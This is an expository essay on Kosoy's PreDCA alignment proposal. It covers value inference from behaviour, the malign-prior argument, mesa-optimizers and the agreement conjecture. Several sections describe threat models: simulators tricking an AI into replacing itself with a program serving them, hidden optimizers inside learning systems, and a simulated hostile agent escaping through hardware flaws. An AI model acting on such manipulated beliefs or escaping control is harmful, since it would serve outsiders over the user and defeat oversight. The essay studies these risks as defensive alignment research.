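Suppose the programmer makes 20 train journeys and chooses between two tickets each time. A policy is then a list of 20 choices, and there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, of them. Assume for now that they are all equally likely. The programmer buys the cheaper ticket on the 18 journeys where it saves several pounds, and the more expensive one on the two where it saves a few pence. Only four policies cost as little as hers or less, because they must include the cheaper ticket on all 18 of those journeys. Four out of 2^20 is 2^(−18), so g is 18. If "spend as little as possible" takes 5 bits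 to describe, its score is 18 − 5 = 13.

| Goal | Policies that do at least as well | g | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend as little as possible | 4 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Make exactly these 20 choices | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Any outcome is equally good | 1,048,576 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Spend as much as possible | 1,048,573 | about 0 | 6 | about −6 |

The values of K are invented, except for the 20 bits needed to list 20 binary choices. The goal of saving money gets 2^13, or 8,192, times as much weight as the goal of making exactly these choices.

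Adding detail to a goal improves its score only if g rises by more than K. The goal "Spend as little as possible, but ignore savings of a few pence and take the more expensive ticket" fits the programmer perfectly, which raises g to 20. But if the added clause takes 4 bits, K rises to 9 and the score falls to 11. The method therefore selects the simpler goal and treats the two more expensive tickets as mistakes.

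No program can compute K for every input, so a physical AI couldn't apply these formulas exactly. When a reader raised this, Leake answered that the AI would make increasingly informed guesses about the quantities, much as one can estimate the probability of a mathematical statement without proving it.

### Which policies count as random

The ticket example gave every policy the same probability. A reader of Leake's post pointed out that this fails badly for a person whose behaviour contains more bits than the brain that produces it, because the inferred goal would then be "act exactly like this brain".

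Suppose the programmer's program is 1,000 bits long (a real brain would need vastly more) and she makes a million yes-or-no choices. If all sequences of choices are equally likely, the chance of matching hers exactly is 2^(−1,000,000), so the goal of acting exactly as she does has a g of 1,000,000. Describing that goal takes only about 1,000 bits, because the description can include her program instead of a list of her choices, so the goal scores about 999,000. Suppose she also serves some 50-bit goal very well, though not perfectly, and one sequence in 2^600,000 serves it as well as hers does. That goal scores 599,950, far below the goal of acting exactly as she does.

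This would make the inference useless. An AI needs a goal that can guide an agent more capable than the programmer, but an agent with the goal "do exactly what she does" would only copy her behaviour, including her mistakes.

The exact goal scores highest only when a program can generate the behaviour from fewer bits than the behaviour contains. Another reader thought the problem arises even without a compact brain, because with N actions available at each step, specifying one more adds one symbol to the goal's description but divides the chance of a random match by N. This overstates the difficulty, since picking out one of N actions takes log₂ N bits, exactly what g gains. In the ticket example, both amounts are 20 bits.

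The remedy is to draw random policies from a simplicity prior, where each additional bit in a policy's shortest program halves its probability. The programmer's own policy then has a probability of about 2^(−1,000) instead of 2^(−1,000,000). Her policy is always among those that do at least as well as she does, so no goal can have a g much above 1,000. The exact goal still takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so it scores about 0. If the policies that serve the 50-bit goal at least as well as she does have a combined probability of 2^(−800), that goal scores 750 and outscores the exact goal.

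| Goal | K | g, uniform prior | Score | g, simplicity prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act exactly like this brain | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The 50-bit goal | 50 | 600,000 | 599,950 | 800 | 750 |

With the simplicity prior, however, the score measures agency only when a goal is hard to serve. A program that always buys the cheaper ticket is very short and spends less than the programmer did. If it is 8 bits long, its probability is 2^(−8), so g for saving money is at most 8, and the score falls from 13 to at most 3. More generally, if a short program could search all policies and find the best one for U, it would need only slightly more bits than U itself, and no agent could score much above zero.

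Kosoy's idealised agents avoid this because they face a mixture of all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. No program can calculate the best policy for that mixture exactly, and approximating it can take a lot of information. The method can infer much less from a person choosing tickets than from a person running a company. The AI would learn most about a person's values from actions that a short program couldn't produce.

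### ADAM

The 2022 formulas treat the agent's beliefs as given. This is a problem because a person's choices depend on both what she wants and what she expects. If the programmer buys a more expensive ticket, she may like expensive tickets, or she may want to save money and wrongly believe this one is refundable.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* introduces a successor that infers the beliefs as well, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). It scores a policy π as follows:

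g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum is over all policies π′ whose expected utility, by U and the beliefs that M represents, is at least that of π.

M is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each machine defines its own Solomonoff prior, because a hypothesis with a short program on one machine may need a long one on another. ADAM uses the choice of machine to represent what the agent finds plausible before it sees any evidence. For each pair of a goal and a set of beliefs, the measure takes the length of the shortest policy that would do at least as well as π according to that pair, then subtracts the length of the pair's shortest joint description. The sup is the highest value that any pair reaches or approaches.

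If the shortest policy that matches the programmer takes 900 bits, and her goal and beliefs together take 120, the pair scores 780. A pair whose goal is to do exactly what she does would score about 0, because it would take about as many bits as her policy.

Kosoy lists four properties of ADAM:

- AIXI, the ideal agent, has an infinite score.
- A computable policy scores at most about K(π), its own description length. Kosoy therefore reads the score as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.
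- There are computable policies of unlimited length whose score is about equal to their description length, so nearly all of their bits contribute.
- Changing the computer used to measure description length changes the score by at most a constant.

The last property improves on an older measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which defines a policy's intelligence as essentially its expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. That prior depends on the choice of universal machine, which makes Legg–Hutter intelligence entirely subjective, as Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. ADAM avoids this problem by also inferring the machine that defines the agent's beliefs. It still measures lengths relative to a fixed reference machine, but changing that machine matters little when the scores are large. The Legg–Hutter measure also assumes that the agent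 receives its reward as an observation, whereas ADAM considers every computable utility function.

ADAM uses the length of the shortest policy that does as well, instead of the total probability of all such policies. Kosoy also considers a variant that keeps the total probability. That variant can't score much higher, since the total includes the shortest policy, but whether the two differ by more than a constant is an open problem. She slightly prefers the version with the shortest policy because she can't show that the variant has the third property above.

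Inferring beliefs and goals together creates its own ambiguity, because choices depend only on the product of probability and utility. Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain is 20 per cent, gains 10 from having an umbrella in the rain, and loses 1 by carrying it on a dry day. Her expected gain from carrying it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. Another person thinks the chance is 50 per cent, gains 4 in the rain, and loses 1.6 on a dry day. His expected gain is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1.6, which is also 1.2. No amount of behaviour can separate the two factors, so Kosoy suggests trying to recover only the product.

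The product is enough for an AI that starts from the user's own beliefs and updates them on evidence, but not for an AI with different starting beliefs. If the AI put the chance of rain at 25 per cent, it would carry the umbrella for the first person, with an expected gain of 1.75, but leave it at home for the second, because carrying it would have an expected loss of 0.2.

ADAM is still a tentative definition, and it inherits AIXI's other problems, including being uncomputable and cartesian. Kosoy's later review of progress on the agenda lists new work on other topics but none on ADAM. More practical measures exist for simpler settings. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines one for causal models and Markov decision processes, which are standard models of step-by-step choice, and gives algorithms for computing it. This measure works with a known utility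 function or a class of candidates, but it would need a much simpler model of the user than PreDCA assumes.

### Can behaviour reveal values at all?

The best-known argument against inferring values from behaviour is in Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function representing what she wants and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer R from it.

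Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner (a map from reward functions to policies) ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. More observation can't help, because they already assume that the observer knows the entire policy, including what the person would do in situations she never encounters. If an AI has to act without knowing the reward function, then for any policy it adopts, some compatible reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret, where regret is the value lost compared with the best policy.

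Results of this kind usually lose their force once the observer prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that simplicity doesn't help here. Any compatible pair contains enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner outputs this policy regardless.
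- She wants to behave exactly as she does, and takes whichever action gives the most immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid behaving as she does, and always takes the action that gives the least.

Reversing both the reward and the planner in the true pair also gives a pair of nearly the same length. In the ticket example, the reversed pair describes a programmer who wants to waste money and reliably does the opposite of what would waste it.

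Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify human irrationality in detail. For example, it has to specify why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is qualitative and depends on an intuitive idea of which explanations are reasonable. The results about the absurd pairs and the reversed twin don't depend on it, though they assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

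They conclude that value learning can't rely on observation alone and also needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they plan. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

#### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy disagrees that the problem defeats an approach based on behaviour. Her measure compares the bits needed to match the agent's performance with the bits needed to state the goal, rather than choosing the pair with the shortest total description. The absurd explanations do badly in that comparison.

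Take the 1,000-bit programmer again, and suppose that matching her performance on her 50-bit goal takes 800 bits. The description lengths below are invented, but the scores follow from the formula once her beliefs are fixed:

| Explanation | Length of planner and reward | Kosoy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing and acts this way regardless | 1,010 | about 0 |
| Wants exactly this behaviour | 1,010 | about 0 |
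| Wants anything but this behaviour | 1,010 | about −1,000 |
| Wants the 50-bit goal, with human biases | 1,300 | 750 |
| Wants the opposite of that goal, with the biases reversed | 1,300 | about −50 |

If she wanted nothing, the shortest policy would do as well as hers, so her 1,000 bits would be wasted. They would also be wasted if she wanted the opposite of her actual goal, because she serves it so badly that almost any short program could match her. Explaining her behaviour as a goal of behaving exactly that way fails, because that goal takes as many bits to describe as the behaviour itself.

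This handles all the examples in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, but it doesn't refute their theorem. The measure rules out the reversed programmer because it scores goals highly only if the agent serves them well, which assumes that people tend to promote what they want, given what they believe. That is a normative assumption, and no observation of the reversed programmer could establish it. Kosoy has supplied the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said was missing. It is short, natural and not specific to humans, which their paper gave no reason to expect.

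Systematic biases make it doubtful that this one assumption is enough to find the right goal among the sensible ones. Suppose the programmer plans her journeys very well but always books late, which costs her a lot of money. If her goal is only to travel cheaply, which takes 50 bits to specify, the late bookings reduce her performance to that of a much cruder 700-bit policy. This goal scores 700 − 50 = 650. Now add a 10-bit clause saying that she likes booking late. She does so well by this standard that only a 1,000-bit policy can match her, and the longer goal scores 1,000 − 60 = 940. The AI would therefore conclude that she enjoys booking late. This mistaken inference becomes stronger the more skilled she is at everything else.

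*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* raises a similar concern, arguing that human biases may be too numerous and systematic for even a very capable framework to separate from what people broadly agree on. The quirks of a civilisation, in its example, might not be filtered out, with possibly awful consequences. The critique also suggests that the theory's view of computation could distort the inference. For instance, most people think that ten copies of a suffering mind are worse than one, but the theory treats the number of copies as undefined. An AI built on it would have to fit these people's values to a utility function that can't depend on the number of copies.

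The preference for simple goals can also select a crude version of what somebody values. A reader of Leake's post compared two goals, one that measures happiness by certain chemical states of the brain and one that captures what people would mean by happiness if they were much wiser. Putting everyone's brain in a vat would satisfy only the first. If the chemical goal takes 100 bits to describe and the other takes 130, and a typical person serves both equally well, the chemical goal gets 2^30 (about a billion) times the weight.

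Kosoy's framework partly addresses this problem because the AI works from the person's whole program, not just from her actual behavior. A person who would refuse the vat serves the chemical goal worse than one who would accept, and this counts against the goal even if nobody ever offers her a vat. But the formula averages over all the situations that her beliefs allow. If offers of vats make up a tiny part of that average, her refusal may not outweigh the chemical goal's 30-bit advantage in simplicity.

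#### Thoughts as behaviour

Kosoy also uses the word "behaviour" more broadly than readers of Armstrong and Mindermann might expect. In the later version of her theory, agents are metacognitive, meaning that they can run programs internally and learn from the outputs. Choosing which program to run counts as an action, and the output counts as an observation, so a policy covers part of what the agent thinks as well as what it does. She speculates that ADAM, applied to humans in this way, would treat some of a person's mental life as input and output.

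This would help with the late bookings. Suppose that every Sunday the programmer works out in her head how much she would save by booking that day, resolves to do it and then forgets. These calculations make sense if she wants to save money, but not if she enjoys booking late. An AI that counted them as behaviour would have evidence that her purchases alone don't provide.

The theorem still applies to the extra evidence, because Armstrong and Mindermann's planner could output a policy that includes thoughts as easily as one that includes only movements. The assumption that people promote what they want can now be applied to more data. But the extra evidence also adds a new source of error, because somebody has to specify which physical events in the brain count as running which program. Under a sufficiently contrived specification, almost any brain could count as having almost any thought.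 Kosoy suggests that the score may need to penalise the complexity of this specification too.

### The uniqueness conjecture

If the method works, the goals with the highest scores should agree with each other. Kosoy didn't expect this for every policy, since there is no natural way to assign a utility function to a rock. She hoped it would hold for policies with very high scores. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states a conjecture for the most favourable case, in which the observer already knows the agent's prior and the policy is AIXI for some computable utility function. Such a policy maximises that function's expected value under the Solomonoff prior.

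Even this agent's utility function can't be strictly unique. Rescaling the function or adding a constant leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, and small changes to a few rewards may not affect what it does. Kosoy therefore asked only for local equivalence. Two utility functions u and v are locally equivalent if, for every possible history x, there are numbers α > 0 and β such that u(y) = αv(y) + β for every history y sufficiently close to x. Two histories are close if they are identical for a long time from the start. The numbers α and β may depend on x.

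The conjecture was that if the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, then the two functions are locally equivalent.

This claim is false. A reader asked whether one could change the utility function in a place that the best policy never reaches. In Go, for example, whether some bizarre position is worth −1 or −1.01 makes no difference to a winning strategy. Kosoy agreed and gave a simple counterexample. If the optimal policy never chooses some action, one can set the utility of everything that follows that action to zero. Zero is the lowest value allowed, so the action becomes even less attractive and the policy is still optimal. But the new function treats all the histories that follow the action alike, even if the original distinguished between them.

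Kosoy suggested four possible repairs:

- Let utility depend only on observations and not on actions.
- Allow only what she calls instrumental rewards, which depend on how the environment would respond to the agent's future actions.
- Compare the two functions only on histories that the policy can lead to.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take.

She saw difficulties with the last two. Comparing the functions only in situations the policy leads to might not be enough for an AI meant to pursue the user's goals better than the user does, because such an AI would reach situations the user doesn't. It is also unclear how to extend the requirement of optimality everywhere to agents with finite scores, a group that includes all humans.

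The same reader then found a counterexample to the first repair. An agent has two buttons and sees either a green or a red light at each step. Let k be the number of green lights before the first red one. The two utility functions are 1 − 2^(−k) and 1 − 3^(−k), which both equal 1 if the light is green forever. Under plausible assumptions about the prior, always pressing the first button is optimal for both, because both increase with k.

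| Green lights before the first red | 1 − 2^(−k) | 1 − 3^(−k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.963 |
| Unending | 1 | 1 |

The functions aren't locally equivalent around the history in which the light is always green, because α would have to equal (3/2)^k for every large k, which is impossible.

The difference matters as soon as the agent has a new option. Suppose it can choose between exactly one green light for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of green forever and a 40 per cent chance of none. The first function assigns 0.6 to the gamble and 0.5 to the certain light, so the agent should gamble. The second assigns 0.667 to the certain light, so the agent should take it instead. An AI with more options than its user would often face such choices, and the user's behaviour would not reveal which function to use.

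This counterexample is limited because "always press the first button" is a very simple policy, so its agency score is small, and Kosoy was mainly interested in policies whose score is infinite. The reader suspected that the problem persists for those policies but couldn't find a concrete example. Kosoy has since marked the conjecture as false in its original form. She added that other versions might be true, but she doesn't mention a proof of one in her later review.

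Kosoy always expected some ambiguity for a human user, whose score is finite. She suggested in 2022 that the AI could settle it arbitrarily or by some risk-averse method. An arbitrary choice between two functions would be harmless if they differed only over a bizarre position in Go, but not if they differed over gambles with the user's life. A risk-averse AI could look for a policy that does acceptably well under every function with a high enough score. In the button example, it would take the gamble, which is worth 0.6 under both functions, because the certain green light is worth only 0.5 under one of them. This protects the user only if something close to her real utility function is among the high scorers, and the late bookings show how it might not be. The method also assumes that she has a utility function, which is a separate dispute.

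## Hostile hypotheses and the arguments that they would be excluded

An AI that infers its user's values needs roughly correct beliefs about which universe the user is in. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a simplicity prior could make an AI wrong about this, and that distant agents might cause the error on purpose. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) sets out the argument along with objections and replies. Christiano's argument strongly influenced Kosoy, who writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that thinking about the attack led her to formulate the problem with cartesian agents.

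### Why an AI might decide that it is in a simulation

The Solomonoff prior weights programs by their length, not their running time. Suppose an AI uses it to predict what the programmer will type next. One program that could make this prediction simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then picks out her keystrokes. The simulation may need surprisingly few bits, because the early universe was simpler to describe than her office is, but picking out one keyboard from all the matter in it needs many. Another program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and record her keystrokes somewhere easy to describe.

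Some very simple universes may have such inhabitants. Using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, as a guide, Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would specify a universe containing intelligent life. If the inhabitants realised how simple their universe was, they would know that simplicity priors used in other universes give it a lot of weight. They could then gain influence in those universes by simulating an AI that was about to make important decisions. They would write the AI's inputs in a location that a short rule could specify, perhaps in the spins of certain particles.

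The following lengths are invented:

| Hypothesis | Bits for the universe | Bits for the rule locating the AI's inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary physics | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Simulation | 350 | 100 | 450 |

The simulators' universe is more complex, but the simulation hypothesis is 250 bits shorter overall, so it starts with 2^250 (about 1.8 × 10^75) times the weight of the ordinary hypothesis. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy uses a difference of 100 bits, which gives odds of about 10^30 to 1, already enough to practically convince the AI. More observations would not change the odds as long as both hypotheses predict them equally well, and the simulators copy the inputs the AI would receive in the ordinary universe.

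The simulators need to depart from the copy only once. In Kosoy's example, they arrange for something wonderful to happen in the simulation if the AI replaces itself with a particular new program, and something horrible if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself, and nothing wonderful happens. This refutes the simulation hypothesis, but by then the new program is running and serving the simulators. Filan mentioned a version in which the AI expects a disaster if it ever departs from a certain policy, so it never does, and never learns that the disaster wouldn't have happened. Kosoy doesn't think limiting an AI to forecasts would prevent the attack, since the simulators could choose forecasts that lead people to do something irreversible.

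A natural objection is that a program that predicts well and then turns hostile must be longer than one that just predicts well. Xu replies that the simulators decide to turn hostile for their own reasons, so the turn follows from the laws of their universe and adds no bits to the program.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a harder problem. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable universe can't, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone who does. This is only partly reassuring, because a real AI would have to use a computable approximation, which beings with enough computing power could simulate. But the odds would then depend on the approximation, so the calculation above would no longer be a reliable guide.

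In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy argues that the details of the prior matter little. In her view, the attack threatens any AI that prefers simple explanations, is cartesian, and can reason well enough to estimate which simple universes contain intelligent life and what that life would want to simulate. She illustrates this with a story in which wizards summon a brilliant being to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, but they don't explain why it is itself rather than one of the wizards or a milkmaid. A simulation built around the being's point of view would explain that, so the being comes to believe it is in one and starts serving the simulators.

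A commenter on the review found it hard to imagine having more than 95 per cent confidence in any such argument, and suggested giving the AI an aversion to this kind of speculation and having it stop and ask a human whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that an AI that stopped for every tiny conflict would never do anything. If it tolerated small conflicts, the simulation hypothesis would dominate, because a cartesian agent would favour it at odds of 2^250 to 1, so high that a confidence threshold of 99.9999 per cent would make no difference.

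Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, gives a different reason for doubt. Wyeth used to think that if the prior gives serious weight to a simulation hypothesis, this is simply good reasoning, so people should take the hypothesis seriously too and the simulators aren't really attacking anyone. He has partly changed his mind. A cartesian AI and its programmer have different priors even if they use the same formula, because each one's hypotheses have to locate that agent's own inputs. The AI could therefore have overwhelming grounds for believing in simulators who target AIs, while the programmer has none.

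### What physicalism removes

A physicalist hypothesis needs no rule to locate the AI's inputs, because the bridge transform of Kosoy and Appel finds the AI by its source code. Without the table's column for that rule, the totals are 300 bits for ordinary physics and 350 for the simulation. Ordinary physics is then favored by a factor of 2^50, about 10^15, and the simulators gain nothing by writing the inputs in a place that is easy to locate.

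The comparison now depends only on the two universes, which leaves some risk because physicalism does not rule out a universe that is simpler than ours and contains simulators. If the simulators' universe took 250 bits to describe instead of 350, the simulation would be ahead by the same factor of 2^50. Kosoy asked the sceptical commenter to imagine a simulation hypothesis that explained the precise values of certain physical constants when no other theory could. A physicalist would also have to take that explanation seriously.

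A cartesian agent might discover physicalism as one of the hypotheses in its prior. AIXI can't, because the hypothesis has to include the agent's source code, and AIXI is uncomputable, so its source code is infinitely long. An agent might manage it if it had a computer that could run short versions of its own program. Kosoy told Filan that discovering physicalism this way would reduce the problem, but that starting as a physicalist would still have advantages.

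### The 2022 argument for inner alignment

PreDCA's main defence against the remaining simulations is its check on precursors, which is meant to discard any hypothesis in which something like an alien is running the AI. Kosoy argued that the same check would also deal with mesa-optimizers, the unintended optimizers that can arise inside a learning system:

1. The AI learns models of the world and calculates its policy from them. It does not learn the policy directly.
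2. Calculating a policy involves control but no learning, so it creates no mesa-optimizers.
3. Any mesa-optimizer must therefore be inside a model, which in this theory is a hypothesis.
4. Any plausible physicalist hypothesis that contains a mesa-optimizer looks like a malign simulation hypothesis, so the AI discards it.

Kosoy only suspected that calculating a policy creates no mesa-optimizers, and she did not prove it.

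The argument applies only to an AI designed to learn a model and calculate a policy separately. Developers train today's large language models to produce actions directly, so somebody would have to build a different kind of AI for the argument to apply.

The claim that planning creates no new agents is convincing if the AI compares every possible policy, because a loop that tries each policy in turn and keeps the best has no room for a hidden agent. But no computer could run that loop for a serious problem. Only 300 yes-or-no choices give about 2 × 10^90 policies, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real planner would have to take shortcuts, such as building on partial plans that have scored well. It might then keep a partial plan because it was good at getting a high score, even if it did little for the user.

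A reader raised this objection in a discussion with Martín Soto, a graduate student in mathematical logic who wrote a summary of PreDCA and the short critique of it in November 2022. Soto first answered that imperfect planning would make an AI less capable but not hostile, since its policy would be the best one plus some random errors. The reader replied that the errors would not be random, because the search selects for whatever survives it, and Soto agreed.

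Kosoy added a caveat about deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. An AI that used this method to find a good policy for a given hypothesis would be learning during the planning step. Such systems often learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, or a Q-function, which does the same for each action in each situation. Kosoy proposed treating these functions as part of the hypothesis.

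That preserves the claim about planning, but it makes the check for precursors harder to apply. The check requires a description of a universe and the programs running in it, but a Q-function is only a set of estimates. It could assign a harmful action far too high a value without describing a simulator or any universe, so the AI would have no precursor to find.

Dangerous hypotheses also probably don't all look like simulations. Soto pointed out that a hypothesis could be slightly wrong about the human in a way that changes what the AI does. For example, a hypothesis could be right about everything except that it wrongly predicts the programmer would happily take a drug that made her delighted with any outcome. It contains no aliens, so it would pass the check, and the AI would serve values she doesn't have. Only evidence about how she would react to the drug could correct the mistake, and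 nobody may ever have offered it to her. Even when a hypothesis does contain simulators, the AI needs a classifier to recognise them, and Kosoy had no concrete plan for building one.

### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy later suggested that PreDCA might be safe without any explicit check for malign agents. Her idea builds on Robert Aumann's theorem that if two people start from the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities must be equal.

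Cartesian agents fall outside the theorem because their priors are the same only in form. For example, suppose Alice is far more influential than Bob. More simulators would want to deceive her, so she should give more credence to being in a simulation than he does, even if they are in the same room looking at the same things. If both come to believe they are in a simulation, they will probably believe in different ones.

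Kosoy's conjecture is that two physicalist agents will reach compatible beliefs, however complicated the translation between their points of view, if they meet these conditions:

- They are in the same physical universe.
- They have a tight causal relationship, so that each can see what the other sees.
- Neither has a privileged location in the universe.
- They start from similar or compatible priors.
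- Perhaps, they have similar utility functions.

She again argues from a simulation, supposing that simulators in some universe want to deceive Alice. Alice watches Bob closely, so they have to simulate him in detail as well, which means that his program also runs in that universe. As a physicalist, Bob expects that he might be anywhere his program runs, so he has as much reason as Alice to think he is in the simulation.

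In PreDCA, the AI takes Alice's place and the programmer takes Bob's. If the AI concludes that it is in a simulation, the programmer should conclude the same. That simulation would also contain her, in the same close contact with the AI, so the AI would still recognise her as its user and infer her values from her program. A mesa-optimizer could influence the AI only through a hypothesis that she ought to believe too, and under that hypothesis the AI would still be working for her. If the conjecture is right, Wyeth's original intuition holds for physicalists.

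The simulators could still succeed even if the AI and the programmer agreed. If both had good reason to believe a simulator's threat, the AI might give in to it on her behalf, much as she would have done herself. The conjecture would rule out an AI that gives in to a threat she has no reason to believe. Preventing both from being wrong together would depend on physicalism's other benefit, that simulation hypotheses lose the advantage of being shorter.

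#### Replacing the user

Soto asked whether simulators could instead make themselves the user by having a tighter causal loop with the AI than the simulated programmer has. They could read the AI's outputs before she sees them, and slow her down by changing details that the AI is unsure about, such as the state of parts of her brain.

Kosoy's reply relied on the revised rule that a hypothesis must contain exactly one user. Suppose the limit for counting as a user is one minute and the programmer normally replies in two seconds. If the simulators delay her by half a second, she still replies well within the limit. If they delay her by more than a minute, the AI will notice, and the simulation will no longer match the ordinary universe. If the simulators also come within the limit, the hypothesis has two users and the AI discards it.

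A rough simulation of the programmer is more worrying. The AI knows her only through its sensors, so the simulators might deceive it with a copy too crude to count as an agent. The programmer would then be missing from the hypothesis, and the simulators could be the only candidates for the user. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy is unsure whether such a copy could deceive the AI, but suggests that the AI's search for agents could be made to accept rough copies. She had also speculated that any adequate copy might have to be an actual agent with similar values.

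If the AI accepted rough copies of the programmer, it would find a user in the simulation, but it would infer that user's values from a copy the simulators had designed. They could make the copy type everything the programmer types and still change what it would choose in situations the AI has never seen. The programmer's own program also doesn't run in a universe that contains only a rough copy of her, so she would have no reason to think she was there. The argument that she and the AI must agree therefore fails in this case.

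#### The condition about utility functions

Kosoy wasn't sure that the agents need similar utility functions. One reason they might is that infra-Bayesian agents plan for the worst case, which depends on what an agent wants. If the chance of rain is somewhere between 20 and 70 per cent, a farmer who needs rain will plan for 20 per cent, and a family that wants a picnic will plan for 70. They have the same beliefs but act as if they disagreed. Kosoy notes that physicalist agents have no proper update rule, and so no well-defined posterior (the beliefs an agent has after taking in the evidence). Agreement between them would have to be defined in terms of their behavior.

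If the theorem holds only when the AI shares the programmer's utility function, the argument is circular. The AI doesn't start with that function. It has to work out what universe it is in, find her there, and infer her values. The theorem would guarantee that the AI reached the beliefs needed to infer her values only if it already shared them. An AI that began by mistaking an alien for its user would have the alien's values, so the theorem wouldn't apply. Kosoy acknowledged that the whole idea might turn out to be a useless tautology.

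Kosoy hoped there might be a way out, by loose analogy with a result about the prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can also prove the statement. "Both FairBots cooperate" is such a statement, because a proof of it would make both of them cooperate. Kosoy did not work out a corresponding proof for an AI and its user.

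#### Is there a proof?

Nobody appears to have proved any version of the conjecture. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* restates it informally as the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture: two physicalist agents in the same universe will converge to similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. This version leaves out the condition about utility functions. Kosoy's later review of progress on the agenda does not list a proof. The conjecture would need an exact statement before anyone could prove it.

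A proof would still apply only to physicalist agents, and Kosoy considers it unclear whether humans are physicalist agents. The programmer's prior may also differ from the prior engineers give the AI. This difference wouldn't matter much if the AI could learn from its mistakes, because shared evidence would bring their beliefs closer together. But some mistakes are irreversible. An AI that replaces itself because of a false belief can't benefit from later evidence. Kosoy thinks this problem may not be critical, but that the AI might have to make more use of the beliefs it infers its user has.

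### Optimizers in the process that updates hypotheses

The precursor check and the agreement conjecture both concern what hypotheses contain. In a discussion of Kosoy's notes, Soto asked whether a mesa-optimizer could instead arise in the process that updates the hypotheses. If the AI tested every hypothesis in turn, the process would be too simple to contain one. A practical AI would need complicated shortcuts for deciding which hypotheses to consider, and an optimizer hidden in them could favour a hypothesis that got the user slightly wrong. Soto thought this was better understood as a failure of alignment than as a failure of ability to find the best hypothesis, because every AI will model people imperfectly and a hidden optimizer could exploit the errors.

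Kosoy rejected the assumption that the AI would rely on a collection of shortcuts. She said it would use an algorithm proved, or at least conjectured, to converge to the correct hypothesis with high probability. She compared this to existing results about support vector machines, which classify data, and about reinforcement learning in small Markov decision processes. She also hoped that an agreement theorem would completely rule out undesirable hypotheses. Soto said that he had misunderstood how much the proposal depended on mathematical guarantees, and that her answer resolved his worry.

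A strong enough guarantee would answer the objection. If a theorem shows that the whole algorithm converges, then no part of the algorithm can stop it from converging, even a part that nobody understands. But nobody has an algorithm with such a guarantee for the kind of AI Kosoy has in mind, and her examples are much easier cases. As she noted, the results for small decision processes assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses, which an agent inside the universe can't take for granted. The theorem would also have to limit the harm done before convergence, because an AI that reaches the right hypothesis after a million observations could still do something catastrophic after a thousand.

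Another participant in the discussion of Soto's summary complained that PreDCA seemed to solve inner alignment by assuming that a suitable learning theory would come along later. Soto also found the solution underwhelming as stated, because its central piece was missing. The complaint is fair to the 2022 argument taken alone, which offers a way to deal with hostile agents inside hypotheses but relies on mathematics that doesn't exist yet to deal with hostile agents elsewhere in the system.

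Kosoy described two ways of getting the mathematics. Researchers could find the theoretical guarantees that she believes deep learning already has, then modify the method to get the ones they want, or they could design a completely different algorithm. Soto had doubted that any procedure could exclude every attack from a huge space of hypotheses. Kosoy replied that cryptographers also face a vast space of attacks, yet have protocols that resist all of them, provided that the model's assumptions hold and certain problems are as hard as researchers conjecture. Soto accepted that the variety of attacks doesn't make a defence impossible. The comparison is encouraging, but a cryptographic proof begins with an exact definition of what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. Kosoy's argument is still informal and needs definitions of that kind.

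### Programs with effects outside the computer

An AI could have the right hypotheses and still cause harm just by thinking. Kosoy's metacognitive agents run programs internally on physical hardware, and a few of those programs might exploit a hardware flaw to affect something outside. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of an AI that is certain its internal computations have no side effects. It might simulate a hostile agent, which then escapes.

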